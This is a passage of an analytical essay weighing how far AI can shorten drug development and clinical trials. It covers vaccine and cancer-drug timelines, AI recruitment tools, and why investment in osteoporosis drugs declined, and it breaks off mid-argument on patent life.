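The vaccine dates come from announcements by BioNTech (2020) of the first injections in Germany and by NIH (2020), the US government's medical research agency, of the start of Moderna's first trial. Both vaccines received emergency authorisation, which has a lower standard than full approval. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine received full approval in August 2021, 16 months after the first dose.

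Amodei's own example is the COVID vaccines, but the size of the effect was probably not the main reason the Pfizer–BioNTech trial was fast. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) reports 8 cases of COVID among vaccinated participants and 162 among those on placebo, an efficacy of 95 percent. The trial also enrolled about 44,000 people in less than four months, and the placebo group caught COVID at a rate of about 7 percent a year, more than three times the rate in the worked example. If the vaccine had prevented only half of infections, the trial would have recorded about 240 cases by the same date, far more than the 87 that the formula requires to show that such a vaccine has any effect. Showing that it prevented more than 30 percent of infections, which was the trial's own standard, would have taken about 400 cases. The epidemic was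 growing that winter, so the trial would probably have reached that number within another month or two.

The companies and the FDA also saved time around the trial. The companies combined phases, running a Phase I/II trial and then a Phase II/III trial. When the first Americans received the vaccine in May 2020, BioNTech (2020) announced that it and Pfizer were already expanding manufacturing, long before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The FDA then reviewed the application in three weeks, from 20 November to 11 December.

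Regulators would have had to drop much of the safety follow-up to approve the vaccines in about two months, as Amodei thinks they arguably should have. The FDA required a median of two months of observation after the second dose, which came three weeks after the first, so a typical participant needed almost three months. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the FDA and the Trump administration clashed over this requirement, and regulators in the UK, Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia authorised the vaccine before the FDA did. Two people in Britain had severe allergic reactions soon after vaccination, and the FDA's reviewers noted that no such reaction had occurred in the trials, even with the two months of follow-up.

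The trial also produced weaker evidence about how long the protection lasts. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that participants in the placebo groups would now receive the vaccine too, which made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

Imatinib is a better example of Amodei's argument. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took 300 milligrams or more a day. According to CancerNetwork, the FDA approved it on the basis of three Phase II studies with no comparison group. Studies like these can be convincing when the effect is large and the disease almost never improves by itself. BioCentury's *FDA approves Novartis' Gleevec for CML* (2001) puts the development time at 32 months and the review time at two and a half months. The FDA judged the drug on blood and bone marrow results instead of survival, and made the approval conditional on further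 studies. The large randomised trial, IRIS, had started in June 2000, but the FDA approved the drug without waiting for its results. Patients also wanted the drug, and IRIS recruited its target of 1,000 in seven months.

Osimertinib followed a similar path. AstraZeneca's chemists designed it for lung cancers that a particular mutation had made resistant to earlier drugs, and a test could identify the patients who had that mutation. *The structure-guided discovery of osimertinib* (Butterworth, Cross and colleagues, 2017) reports that tumours responded in the first group of patients. The FDA granted accelerated approval, which depends on later confirmation, three months ahead of its deadline. It based the decision on tumour responses in 411 patients in two trials, as The Hospitalist reported. Regular approval followed on 30 March 2017, according to FDA's *Osimertinib (TAGRISSO)*, four years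 after the first dose. It relied on a Phase III trial, AURA3, in which patients on osimertinib lived a median of 10.1 months before their cancer grew or they died, according to AJMC's *Osimertinib Receives Full Approval for NSCLC With a Specific EGFR Mutation* (2017).

Both cancer drugs had large effects, and the FDA accepted an early measurement of them. The trials were small and had no comparison group, and the reviews were quick. Each drug still took almost three years. That is less than a third of the ten years that a typical drug spends in development, which supports Amodei's view that excellent drugs move faster. But his figure of one year would require another threefold reduction, and a larger effect would have saved little more time. Most of the remaining time went into finding the dose, enrolling patients and watching them long enough to see whether the responses lasted. These programmes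 are also among the fastest on record, so an equally good drug for a disease that is harder to study would probably take longer.

### Ten attempts or two

A higher success rate shortens the wait for a treatment, even though each trial takes just as long. If 10 percent of the drugs that enter trials are approved, companies need an average of ten attempts for each approval, compared with two if 50 percent are approved.

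Suppose researchers test one drug at a time against a disease, and each failure takes four years and each success takes ten. At a success rate of 10 percent, nine failures precede the first success on average, so patients wait an average of 46 years. At 50 percent, one failure precedes it on average, and the average wait falls to 14 years, even though no trial is any shorter. In reality companies test many drugs at once, so the gain would mainly be more approvals. A thousand drugs entering trials would produce 500 approvals instead of 100.

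Amodei's forecast assumes that each problem will take "a few tries", which is optimistic at today's success rate. If each drug has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 27 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 88 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't, because several drugs may rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease. So Amodei needs AI to find drugs with larger effects, which would shorten each try, and to raise the success rate, which would reduce the number of tries. Teslo accuses him of confusing these two improvements.

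Confidence in a drug can also shorten its development programme without shortening any single trial. A company that is almost sure of its drug can start Phase III before it has finished analysing Phase II, and build a factory while it waits, as Pfizer and BioNTech did. A company with a one-in-ten chance of success would usually be foolish to spend the money. The three main trials of a heart drug take about five and a half years of a roughly ten-year programme, so there is a lot of time to save between them.

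A higher success rate helps least in Phase III, however, where Teslo is most concerned about cost and length. By Chancellor's figures, each approval today takes about fifteen programmes in Phase I and seven in Phase II, but only two in Phase III, because most weak drugs have already dropped out. Perfect prediction would cut the number in Phase I from fifteen to one, but would only halve the number in Phase III. The total number of Phase III trials would also rise. Of every thousand drugs that enter testing today, about 132 reach Phase III. If 500 of the thousand won approval, at least 500 would have to go through Phase III, and hospitals would need to find patients for almost four times as many of these trials, which are the largest.

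## How much of the running of a trial can AI speed up?

AI can speed up the work of running a trial, but it can't make a drug act sooner or a disease progress faster. Suppose a trial takes five years, and doctors have to follow every patient for three of them. The other two years are spent setting up hospital sites, finding patients and handling data. If AI halved the time this work takes, the trial would still take four years, and if AI did the work instantly, the trial would take three.

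Teslo thinks that without deep regulatory reform, AI's help "at the margins" is "unlikely to shrink trial timelines or costs at scale". Most of the measurements so far support her. Her claim is weakest for the many trials that spend most of their time recruiting patients.

### Where the time goes

The start-up times in the table come from *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale*, for which the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research surveyed eight drug companies about their pivotal cancer trials (those intended to support approval) between 2020 and 2025. The recruitment time is IQVIA's median for 2025, as reported in Applied Clinical Trials. The data-cleaning figure is an average from 2017, calculated by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university group that surveys drug companies, and reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Surmounting eClinical data volume and diversity*.

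| Stage | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Final protocol to first open hospital | 4 months in the US, 10 elsewhere | Contracts, budgets, ethics review |
| First open hospital to three-quarters open | 10 months in the US, 1 to 4 elsewhere | The same, hospital by hospital |
| Recruitment | 16 months | Finding, checking and persuading patients |
| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to years | The drug and the disease |
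| Last patient's last visit to final data | 5 weeks | Checking and correcting records |

The rows don't add up to the length of a trial, because the first hospitals recruit while others are still negotiating. Recruitment takes sixteen months, about 70 percent of the 22.5 months that Cho and colleagues found for the median Phase III trial. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of trials. In trials that follow patients for years, recruitment's share is much smaller.

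### Opening hospitals

Before a hospital can enrol anyone, the sponsor has to agree a contract and a budget with it and get an ethics committee's approval. The companies surveyed by Friends of Cancer Research blamed slow openings in the United States on long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and understaffed hospitals. The first American hospital opened a median of 124 days after the final protocol, compared with 308 days elsewhere. Opening three-quarters of the planned hospitals took another 309 days in the United States and 34 to 126 in other regions. Adding medians is not strictly correct, but it gives about 14 months for the United States and 11 to 14 for the rest of the world, so the United States is less far behind over the whole process than it is after the first hospital opens.

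A language model can draft a contract or an ethics application in minutes, but the hospital's lawyers still have to agree to the contract and the ethics committee still has to meet. WCG's *Accelerating Study Activation* (2025), a presentation by a company that sells trial services, puts the median time to open a trial at 9.4 months for academic centres and hospitals and 4.8 months for independent sites and doctors' practices. Independent sites may take on simpler trials, but they do much the same paperwork, so the gap suggests that the number of people who have to approve the paperwork matters more than how fast it is written.

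Earlier software did not solve the problem either. Tufts CSDD's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018) found that going from identifying a site to completing its start-up took 31.4 weeks, a month longer than ten years before, although companies had bought new technology to shorten the process. One in ten of the sites never opened, and many of the others recruited fewer patients than planned.

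Those failures are the reason for using AI to choose sites. A model can estimate how well a hospital will recruit from its record in past trials, the number of suitable patients in its files, and the other trials competing for those patients. The sponsor can then avoid hospitals likely to recruit nobody, saving the months it would have spent negotiating with them.

Opening trial sites faster could shorten trials considerably. Pharma Focus Europe's *Optimising Clinical Trial Start-Up* reports that the average interval between site openings was crucial to how long recruitment took. The median interval was five days, and about three days in the fastest quarter of trials. At five-day intervals, a trial with 100 sites would need 16 months to open them all; at three-day intervals, it would need 10. But sponsors that open sites quickly are probably well organised in other ways too, so the shorter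 interval may not be the only reason they recruit faster. A lack of financial incentive isn't the obstacle, since McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* estimates that cutting 12 months from development can add more than $400 million to the value of a company's portfolio.

### Finding patients

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* calls recruitment the most mature use of AI in running trials. A patient's eligibility may depend on their diagnosis, the stage of their disease or whether they have taken certain drugs. Research staff can search hospital databases for some of these details, but many appear only in doctors' notes, which staff read one chart at a time. An AI tool finds the passages in a patient's notes relevant to each requirement, and a language model uses them to assess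 whether the patient meets it.

*AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a randomised trial of one such tool, called RECTIFIER. The group's researchers needed patients for COPILOT-HF, a trial of a programme to get people with heart failure onto the best existing treatment. They randomly assigned 4,476 potential participants to manual or AI screening. In the AI group, staff briefly checked the charts that the tool had judged eligible. Over the same period, AI screening found 458 eligible patients and manual screening found 284. Callers then invited these patients to join, without knowing which method had selected them, and 35 enrolled from the AI group compared with 19 from the manual group.

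The lead author, Ozan Unlu, concluded that AI "could almost halve the time it takes to complete enrollment". That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the estimate rests on only 54 enrolments. By the method used for hazard ratios in the previous section, a split of 35 to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is consistent with a true advantage anywhere from less than 10 percent to more than threefold. Unlu and two colleagues hold shares in a company called AIwithCare.

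Fewer than one in ten of the eligible patients in each group enrolled. AI gave the callers a longer list, but patients on it were about as likely to join as those on the shorter one. The tool would therefore halve recruitment time only where reading charts is the bottleneck and the hospital still has plenty of suitable patients to find. Heart failure is common, so COPILOT-HF was a favourable case. In a rare disease, a hospital might find all of its eligible patients in a week and then have to wait for new ones.

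A second randomised comparison found no time saving. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a test of human reviewers, AI alone and the two together on hundreds of real patient records. Reviewers with AI were the most accurate, followed by reviewers alone and then AI alone, but reviewers spent about 37 minutes on each chart with or without AI. The results probably differ from Boston's because AI read the charts first there and staff checked only those it picked out, whereas the cancer reviewers went through every chart with AI's help. Ravi Parikh, who co-led the cancer study, still expects the gain in accuracy to bring a busy cancer centre 10 to 20 more screened patients a week. Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

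Larger savings on the task itself are possible. Rosenthal et al. (2025) tested MSK-MATCH on the past records of 731 patients and six breast cancer trials. The system settled 61.9 percent of cases by itself and passed the rest to staff, with an overall accuracy of 98.6 percent. For the cases that needed a person, it cut review time from 20 minutes to 43 seconds, according to MDLinx's *Inside the shift*. At those speeds, one person would need about six weeks to review all 731 charts by hand, or about half a day with the tool.

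Trials would not finish six weeks sooner as a result, because patients with newly diagnosed cancer arrive over months, however quickly AI reads their records. The study also used old records and enrolled nobody. Another tool, TrialGPT, cut screening time by 42.6 percent in a user study, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that nobody has yet shown such gains in a hospital's routine work.

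AI can also enlarge the pool of eligible patients. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes Trial Pathfinder, which uses the records of patients outside trials to estimate how loosening a trial's entry conditions would change its results. Before recruitment begins, a sponsor can drop conditions that exclude many people but do little for safety or the clarity of the result.

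People still have to persuade patients to join trials. In Targeted Oncology (2026), an expert named Beg argues that AI is not currently ready to decide eligibility or manage consent by itself in most cancer studies. AI helps by giving staff more time to discuss these matters with patients.

### Documents, monitoring and data

*New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* (Getz, 2025) summarises a Tufts survey from mid-2024 of 302 people at 79 drug companies and contractors. Across 36 uses of AI, respondents estimated an average time saving of 18 percent, after allowing for the time spent checking the output. The estimates varied widely by task, from about 10 percent for writing the report of a trial to 63 percent for assembling the documents for a regulatory submission and 75 percent for monitoring patients.

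These are companies' own estimates, and only 11 percent of the companies had fully adopted AI in their trials. The survey's figure for reports is probably too low for today's tools, because language models write far better than they did in 2024. If the estimates are accurate, cutting the two years of work in the five-year example by 18 percent would save about four months, or 7 percent of the trial.

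A more recent Tufts analysis estimates how much time an AI agent from Medable could save over a whole development programme. The agent helps with monitoring, the work of checking that hospitals follow the protocol and record their data correctly, for which sponsors traditionally send staff to each hospital. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports that the agent could shorten the development of a cancer drug by about 10 weeks, through fewer visits, quicker enrolment and earlier completion of the data. PharmaVoice gives about 18 weeks for what appears to be the same analysis.

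Both numbers come from a model that uses time savings Medable supplied, according to pharmaphorum's *Medable, Tufts CSDD value AI gain at $21m net per programme*. So the analysis mainly shows what Medable's estimates would be worth if they are right. Even then, a saving of 10 to 18 weeks is only 2 to 3.5 percent of a ten-year programme.

After the last patient's last visit, staff resolve errors and gaps in the data, then lock the database so that nobody can change it once the analysis begins. Tufts found that this took an average of 33.4 days in 2007 and 36.1 in 2017. eClinical Solutions, a company that sells data software and worked with Tufts on a later study, reports a further rise of 32 percent at large drug companies since 2017. Data software presumably improved over those years, but trials also collected more data from more sources, and the extra work outweighed any gain.

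Much of the delay is avoidable without AI. Bickford, Zieker and colleagues, in *Accelerating CSR Timelines*, report that IQVIA shortened the interval from 60 days to 28 by cleaning data as they arrived instead of at the end. They credit changes in process, and next aim to produce the statistical tables in days instead of weeks. These are a contractor's figures for its own service. Speeding up this stage further would save little, since eliminating a five-week wait altogether would shorten a five-year trial by about 2 percent.

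### Predicting how untreated patients would fare

Statistical models could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Researchers train a model on the records of past patients, then use it to predict how each new participant would do without the drug. Some people call the prediction a "digital twin". The trial still has a real comparison group, but the analysis adjusts for the predictions, which removes some of the variation between patients that obscures the drug's effect.

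The better the predictions, the fewer patients a trial needs. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as blood pressure or a memory score, let r be the correlation between predicted and actual results. Adjusting for the predictions removes a share r² of the variation, and the number of patients needed falls by the same share. A trial that would need 400 patients without the adjustment needs 300 if r is 0.5 and about 204 if r is 0.7.

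A sponsor may prefer to take the whole reduction from the comparison group, since patients usually hope to get the new drug. With r at 0.5, a trial with 200 patients in each group could keep 200 on the drug and cut the comparison group to 120. The total would be 320, rather than the 300 needed if both groups shrank equally, because unequal groups are less efficient. At a steady pace, recruitment would take about 13 months instead of 16.

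The method works less well for the trials that take longest. Heart attacks and fractures are rare and hard to predict for any one person, so the correlation r tends to be low. With an r of 0.2, a trial would need only 4 percent fewer patients. The predictions also don't shorten follow-up, because each patient on the drug still has to take it for as long as before.

Replacing the whole comparison group with predicted patients would further reduce the number of patients needed. It would also avoid the problem in the imatinib trial, where most of the comparison group switched to the new drug. But the result would depend on the model being right. If ordinary care has improved since the model's training data were collected, the model will predict worse outcomes than patients would have without the new drug, and a useless drug may look effective. Recruiting more patients would not correct that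 error. If the trial keeps a randomised comparison group, a poor model only fails to reduce the number of patients needed.

### Formation Bio

Formation Bio's whole business depends on running trials faster. It buys three or four promising drugs a year, runs their trials itself and sells the successful ones. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI can save up to 50 percent of a trial's time by speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and the matching of drugs to diseases. Ben Liu, the company's founder and chief executive, shares Teslo's view that trials, not drug discovery, limit the supply of new medicines.

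The 50 percent figure is the company's own, and it is a maximum. Formation Bio does not use AI to shorten the period in which patients take the drug, so a trial can be halved only if that period is a small part of it. If patients take a drug for three months in a two-year trial, the other 21 months are spent on work that AI might speed up, and cutting that work by 57 percent would halve the trial. In the five-year trial with three years of follow-up, doing the other two years of work instantly would save only 40 percent.

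Liu also says that Formation Bio has sold two drugs, one to Sanofi for €545 million and another, in which it held a minority stake, to Eli Lilly for a total of almost $2 billion. The prices suggest that the company chooses drugs well, but they don't show that it runs trials faster, because buyers pay for what they expect a drug to earn and might have paid a similar price after a slow trial. A better test of speed would compare how long the company's trials took, from start to finish, with similar trials run by others.

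### How marginal are the savings?

The industry's statistics do not yet show trials getting faster. Roland, who directs research at IQVIA, sees evidence that AI has had an effect, but "not on overall speed or efficiency". Programmes that finished in 2025 are a poor test, since a typical one started around 2015, long before today's tools existed. Recruitment is a fairer test because it responds sooner, and the median recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. But that rise overstates the problem. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials, which take longer to recruit than others, recruited faster in 2025 but made up a larger share of the total.

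In a survey of 200 senior decision-makers conducted for the software company Medidata, 72.9 percent of those with more than 18 months' experience with AI reported shorter trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). That figure counts any reduction equally, whether a week or a year.

The case for larger savings depends on recruitment, and the five-year example understates that case. Every patient in the example needs three years of follow-up, perhaps because the drug acts slowly. But many trials can stop once they have recorded enough events, so enrolling more patients can shorten them. The trial in the previous section with a hazard ratio of 0.7 needed 19,400 patient-years. The table shows how long that trial would take if patients joined at a steady pace, nobody dropped out and the drug worked from the first day.

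| Recruitment | Patients | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 a year for two years | 5,000 | 4 years 11 months |
| 5,000 a year for one year | 5,000 | 4 years 5 months |
| 5,000 a year for two years | 10,000 | 2 years 11 months |

If AI doubled the pace of recruitment, the sponsor would save only six months by stopping at the same number of patients. It would save two years, or 40 percent of the trial, if it kept recruiting for the full two years. That saving would be more than marginal and would require no change in the law.

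Many diseases probably have enough patients for trials. Winship Cancer Institute notes that fewer than 10 percent of adults with cancer join a trial, although most say they are willing to. But no one has yet used AI to double the pace of recruitment across a large drug trial. The Boston result comes from one hospital group, and a trial at a hundred hospitals would still need the contracts, staff and consent discussions that slow recruitment now. Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at IQVIA, calls recruitment the greatest opportunity to speed up trials, but writes in Applied Clinical Trials that technology alone cannot fix the shortage of capacity at hospitals.

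Teslo is therefore right about what AI has achieved so far, but too pessimistic about common-disease trials that can finish sooner by enrolling more patients. For trials with a fixed follow-up of several years, her forecast holds however much AI speeds up the paperwork. Enrolling more patients to save time is also expensive. A sponsor that recruits 10,000 patients instead of 5,000 pays for the same number of patient-years, but has to find, screen and enrol twice as many people. In Teslo's main example of a neglected disease, trials of that size already cost more than investors will pay.

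## Why did investment in osteoporosis drugs fall?

Osteoporosis is Teslo's main evidence that good drug candidates are not enough. She argues that companies can use a test in rats to predict which drugs are likely to work, and that most drugs reaching Phase III succeed. Yet companies have nearly stopped developing new ones, she says, because proving that a drug prevents fractures costs too much. Her figures are roughly right, with some exceptions. Her explanation is less well supported, because companies had to run the same kind of trial when they were investing heavily.

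### The disease and the rat

Some cells constantly break down old bone while others build new bone. In osteoporosis, cells break down bone faster than others replace it, and bones become weak enough to snap in a minor fall. Doctors usually diagnose the disease by measuring bone density with X-rays. According to *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis*, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. One in three women and one in five men over 50 will have a fracture because of the disease. Between 20 and 30 percent of people who break a hip die within a year.

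Women lose bone quickly after menopause because their ovaries stop producing oestrogen, a hormone that slows the breakdown of bone. Researchers can imitate this by removing a rat's ovaries. *Study design considerations for mandibular and maxillary research* reports that both women and rats lose bone fast at first and then more slowly, lose more of the spongy bone inside than of the dense shell, and absorb less calcium from food. Osteoporosis drugs also have similar effects in both species. FDA guidelines from 1994 described the rat as an excellent model, according to *Ovariectomized rat model of osteoporosis*.

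Rat studies predict human bone loss well because the loss has the same cause in both species and researchers can measure it the same way. They are worse at predicting a drug's other effects, such as whether it causes strokes in 70-year-old women.

### Do osteoporosis drugs succeed more often?

Teslo writes that 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with roughly 57.8 percent across all diseases, but gives no source for either number. The closest published match for the first is the data company GlobalData's benchmark of 83 percent for postmenopausal osteoporosis drugs, which Pharmaceutical Technology quotes. The second is close to Chancellor's 55.0 percent and to the 58.1 percent that Pharmacy Times' *Oncology Drugs Have Lower Approval Success Rates Than Other Conditions* reported from an earlier industry study.

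Osteoporosis drugs that pass Phase III seem less likely than others to be approved. GlobalData gives them a 60 percent chance of approval once the sponsor has applied, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, while Chancellor's figure for all diseases is 91.8 percent. Multiplying the chance of passing Phase III by the chance of approval gives about 50 percent both for osteoporosis drugs and for drugs for all diseases, so the advantage that Teslo describes disappears by the time of approval.

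Osteoporosis drugs have their main advantage in the earlier phases. GlobalData puts their success rates at 65 percent in Phase I and 57 percent in Phase II, well above Chancellor's 47.3 and 28.0 percent for all drugs. About 18 percent of osteoporosis drugs would make it from first dose to approval, compared with 6.7 percent of all drugs. The comparison is rough, since two companies compiled the figures in different ways and few osteoporosis drugs have gone through trials. But it supports Teslo's premise that drugmakers can pick candidates unusually well in this disease.

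Tests in rats may explain only part of osteoporosis drugs' success. Sponsors measure bone density in patients during Phase II, so they know what the drug does to human bone before they start Phase III. Many osteoporosis drugs also work the same way as an earlier drug that succeeded.

If Teslo's Phase III success rate of 83.7 percent is right, better prediction can't reduce the number of Phase III programmes by much. Companies run about 1.2 programmes for each one that succeeds, and a perfect AI would lower that to 1, a reduction of 16 percent.

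### A trial of 16,000 women

Teslo's figures for the size and cost of fracture trials come from her earlier case study, *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. According to the case study, Phase III trials measuring fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often run for three to five years or more, and cost more than $500 million, sometimes over $1 billion. That works out at roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per participant.

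Teslo's range describes the largest trials better than the typical one. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, writes that fracture trials generally need "several thousand participants". Romosozumab, the newest approved osteoporosis drug, had two main trials with just over 11,000 participants combined, a total within the range Teslo gives for a single trial.

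The upper end of the range matches LOFT, Merck's trial of odanacatib. Bone, Dempster and colleagues (2014), in *Odanacatib for the treatment of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, describe the drug as an inhibitor of cathepsin K, an enzyme the body uses to dissolve bone. Between September 2007 and November 2009, the investigators randomly assigned 16,071 women to a weekly tablet of odanacatib or a placebo. All the women also received vitamin D and calcium. According to Medicine Matters, the trial involved 388 centres in 40 countries and followed women for a median of three years.

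The drug worked. The table shows how many women in each group had a fracture, and how many fractures a trial needs to detect an effect of that size, according to the standard sample-size formula.

| Fracture | Odanacatib | Placebo | Hazard ratio | Total recorded | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, on X-ray | 251 (3.7%) | 542 (7.8%) | 0.46 | 793 | 70 |
| Hip | 65 (0.8%) | 125 (1.6%) | 0.53 | 190 | 104 |
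| Any bone outside the spine | 412 (5.1%) | 541 (6.7%) | 0.77 | 953 | 615 |

Hip fractures are the most dangerous kind and the rarest. Merck chose women at high risk for its trial, but Papapoulos (2021), in *Incidence of hip and subtrochanteric femoral*, reports that only 0.58 percent of those on placebo broke a thigh bone, including at the hip, in a minor accident each year. Merck planned to continue until 237 women had a fracture, which must mean a hip fracture, because the other kinds were far more common. By the formula, 237 fractures are enough to detect a reduction of about a third.

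A trial of odanacatib that counted only spine fractures would have needed fewer than 2,000 women over the same three years. Showing that the drug protected the spine, the hip and other bones would have taken about 10,000. Merck could not know this in advance, but fracture trials seem to be enormous largely because sponsors want to prove all three benefits.

A small trial would probably have missed odanacatib's main harm, an increase in strokes. *Odanacatib LOFT trial (McClung 2019)*, an online summary of the results, reports that strokes were 37 percent more common on the drug. By the same formula, a trial would need about 420 strokes to reliably detect an increase of that size. Merck abandoned the drug after twelve years of development. IFP estimates the cost at about $1.6 billion in today's money, much of it for trials, so Teslo's upper figure of $1 billion for a single trial is plausible.

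Odanacatib fits poorly with Teslo's conclusion that investment slowed "not because the biology failed". Merck paid for the full trial. The drug prevented fractures, as the biology predicted, but failed because of a harm that took a huge trial to find.

### How empty is the pipeline?

Teslo writes that only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Her case study names EB613, a tablet from Entera Bio, and AGA2118, an antibody from Angitia. The case study lists AGA2118 in Phase II, and Pharmaceutical Technology lists EB613 in the same phase, so "late-stage" somewhat overstates their progress. EB613 is also not entirely new, since its active ingredient is teriparatide, which patients already take by injection.

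Commercial databases list far more products. *Osteoporosis Drugs in Development* (2022), a market-research report, counts 23 company products in Phase III and 10 in Phase II. Such counts can include copies of existing drugs, such as Samsung Bioepis's version of the antibody denosumab, which reached Phase III. Copies make treatment cheaper, but they aren't evidence that companies are investing in new ideas.

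PhRMA's *Medicines in Development for Osteoporosis* (2016), from the US drug industry's trade association, listed nine medicines. That list covers every phase of testing and includes new uses for drugs already on sale, so a fall from nine to two overstates the decline. Some of the drop also reflects drugs that left development, such as romosozumab, which was approved in 2019, and odanacatib, which failed. But the supply of replacements has shrunk. Kawaguchi notes that no osteoporosis drug with a new mechanism has reached the world market since romosozumab.

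These are counts of drugs, and Teslo gives no figures for companies' spending on osteoporosis over time. Investment probably did fall, but how much is uncertain.

### Other reasons to stop investing

According to IFP, companies have had to run large fracture trials to win approval since the mid-1990s. Merck still enrolled 16,000 women more than a decade later, and romosozumab's developers ran their trials after that. The requirement therefore can't by itself explain why companies later stopped investing. Either the trials became harder or the rewards became smaller, and the availability of cheap, effective drugs had both effects.

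The most widely used osteoporosis drugs are bisphosphonates, such as alendronate, which slow the breakdown of bone and are now available as cheap generics. Citeline's *Regenerating Interest In Novel Drugs For Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, written while romosozumab was still in Phase III, warned that new drugs would have to succeed in a "highly generic market" and win over insurers that had plenty of low-cost alternatives. A company must therefore prove that its drug is better than the generics, or sell it at a price that won't cover the cost of the trial.

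Existing drugs also make it harder to justify giving a placebo to people at high risk of fracture. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* reports that recent trials have compared new drugs with existing ones for this reason. Such comparisons can require much larger trials. Showing that a drug as good as odanacatib prevents hip fractures takes about 27,000 patient-years against a placebo, or 9,000 women for three years. If odanacatib were the standard treatment and a new drug reduced hip fractures by a further 30 percent, the trial would need about 144,000 patient-years, or 48,000 women for three years. Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were raising the standard that new ones had to meet.

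Safety scares have probably discouraged companies too. Romosozumab carries a warning about heart risks. The European Medicines Agency restricted another drug, strontium ranelate, in 2014, according to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*. *Digital twin simulations with a micro-multiphysics agent-based model* notes that long treatment with denosumab raises the risk of unusual thigh fractures. But problems with existing drugs can also create an opportunity for safer ones, which is how Citeline saw the side effects of bisphosphonates.

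Weak sales are a stronger explanation. IFP says that few patients adopted romosozumab, because it is expensive, has to be injected and carries a heart warning. It also says that fewer than 15 percent of people who have had a fracture receive any osteoporosis drug. Teslo rightly treats this as an unmet medical need, but it also suggests to investors that a good new drug may not sell.

The evidence can't fully separate these causes from the cost of trials, because whether a trial is too expensive depends on what the drug will earn. At Teslo's success rate, a $750 million trial is worth running if the company values an approved drug at more than about $900 million when it starts the trial. A company might decline because the trial costs too much or because generics have pushed the drug's value down to $500 million, and the pipeline would look equally empty in both cases.

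The best direct evidence for Teslo's explanation comes from the interviews in her case study. Miranda Toledano, Entera Bio's chief executive, said a fracture trial would be prohibitively expensive for a company of its size. Alan Ezekowitz, who advises a venture capital firm, said the cost of fracture trials made promising new targets commercially unattractive. Both would benefit from cheaper trials, but they also know how investment decisions are made. They were describing the barrier that companies face today, with generics already on the market.

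In December 2025, the FDA accepted bone density in place of fractures as a measure of benefit in osteoporosis trials (ASBMR, *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials*, 2025). IFP estimates that this could bring the cost of a trial below $100 million. The change allows a better test of Teslo's explanation that trial cost was the main obstacle. If new drugs enter trials over the next few years even though generics, safety worries and poor sales remain, Teslo is right. His explanation will look much weaker if few do.

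### What happened in cancer research

For broader evidence, Teslo cites *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), which studied whether companies avoid cancer drugs that take a long time to test. Nobody can observe a trial that a company decided not to run, so the three economists used patients' survival to predict how long a trial would take. Trials take longer when patients live longer, because researchers have to wait for deaths. The economists give the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for the 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

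They combined patient records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Cancers that had spread to distant organs, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, with a survival rate of about 70 percent, had just over 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials on average.

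To check whether that pattern only reflected fewer scientific opportunities in early cancers, Budish and colleagues compared blood cancers with solid tumours. In leukaemia, the FDA accepts blood and bone marrow results in place of survival, as it did for imatinib. Among the approvals they could classify, 92 percent for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 percent for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate.

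Teslo mistakenly describes this as 112 percent more private R&D investment. The figure is for the number of trials, including publicly funded ones, regardless of their cost. It falls to 78 percent when the economists adjust for the number of patients with each cancer, and to 59 percent when they adjust for years of life lost. The last estimate has a large standard error, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 136 percent. The 92 and 53 percent figures are based on only 39 drug approvals.

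Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and solid tumours had similar numbers of trials. Blood cancers had more trials only where survival was longer. This makes the result more convincing, because easier science alone should have given blood cancers more trials at every survival rate. Some other difference between the two could still explain the pattern, but it would have to matter more for cancers with longer survival.

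### The patent clock

Long trials might put off any funder, since everyone prefers results sooner. Budish and colleagues argue that companies have another reason to avoid them. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies almost always file before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves the company one year less to sell the drug without competition.

They express the value of that protected period as a number of years of monopoly sales, discounted to the date of the invention:

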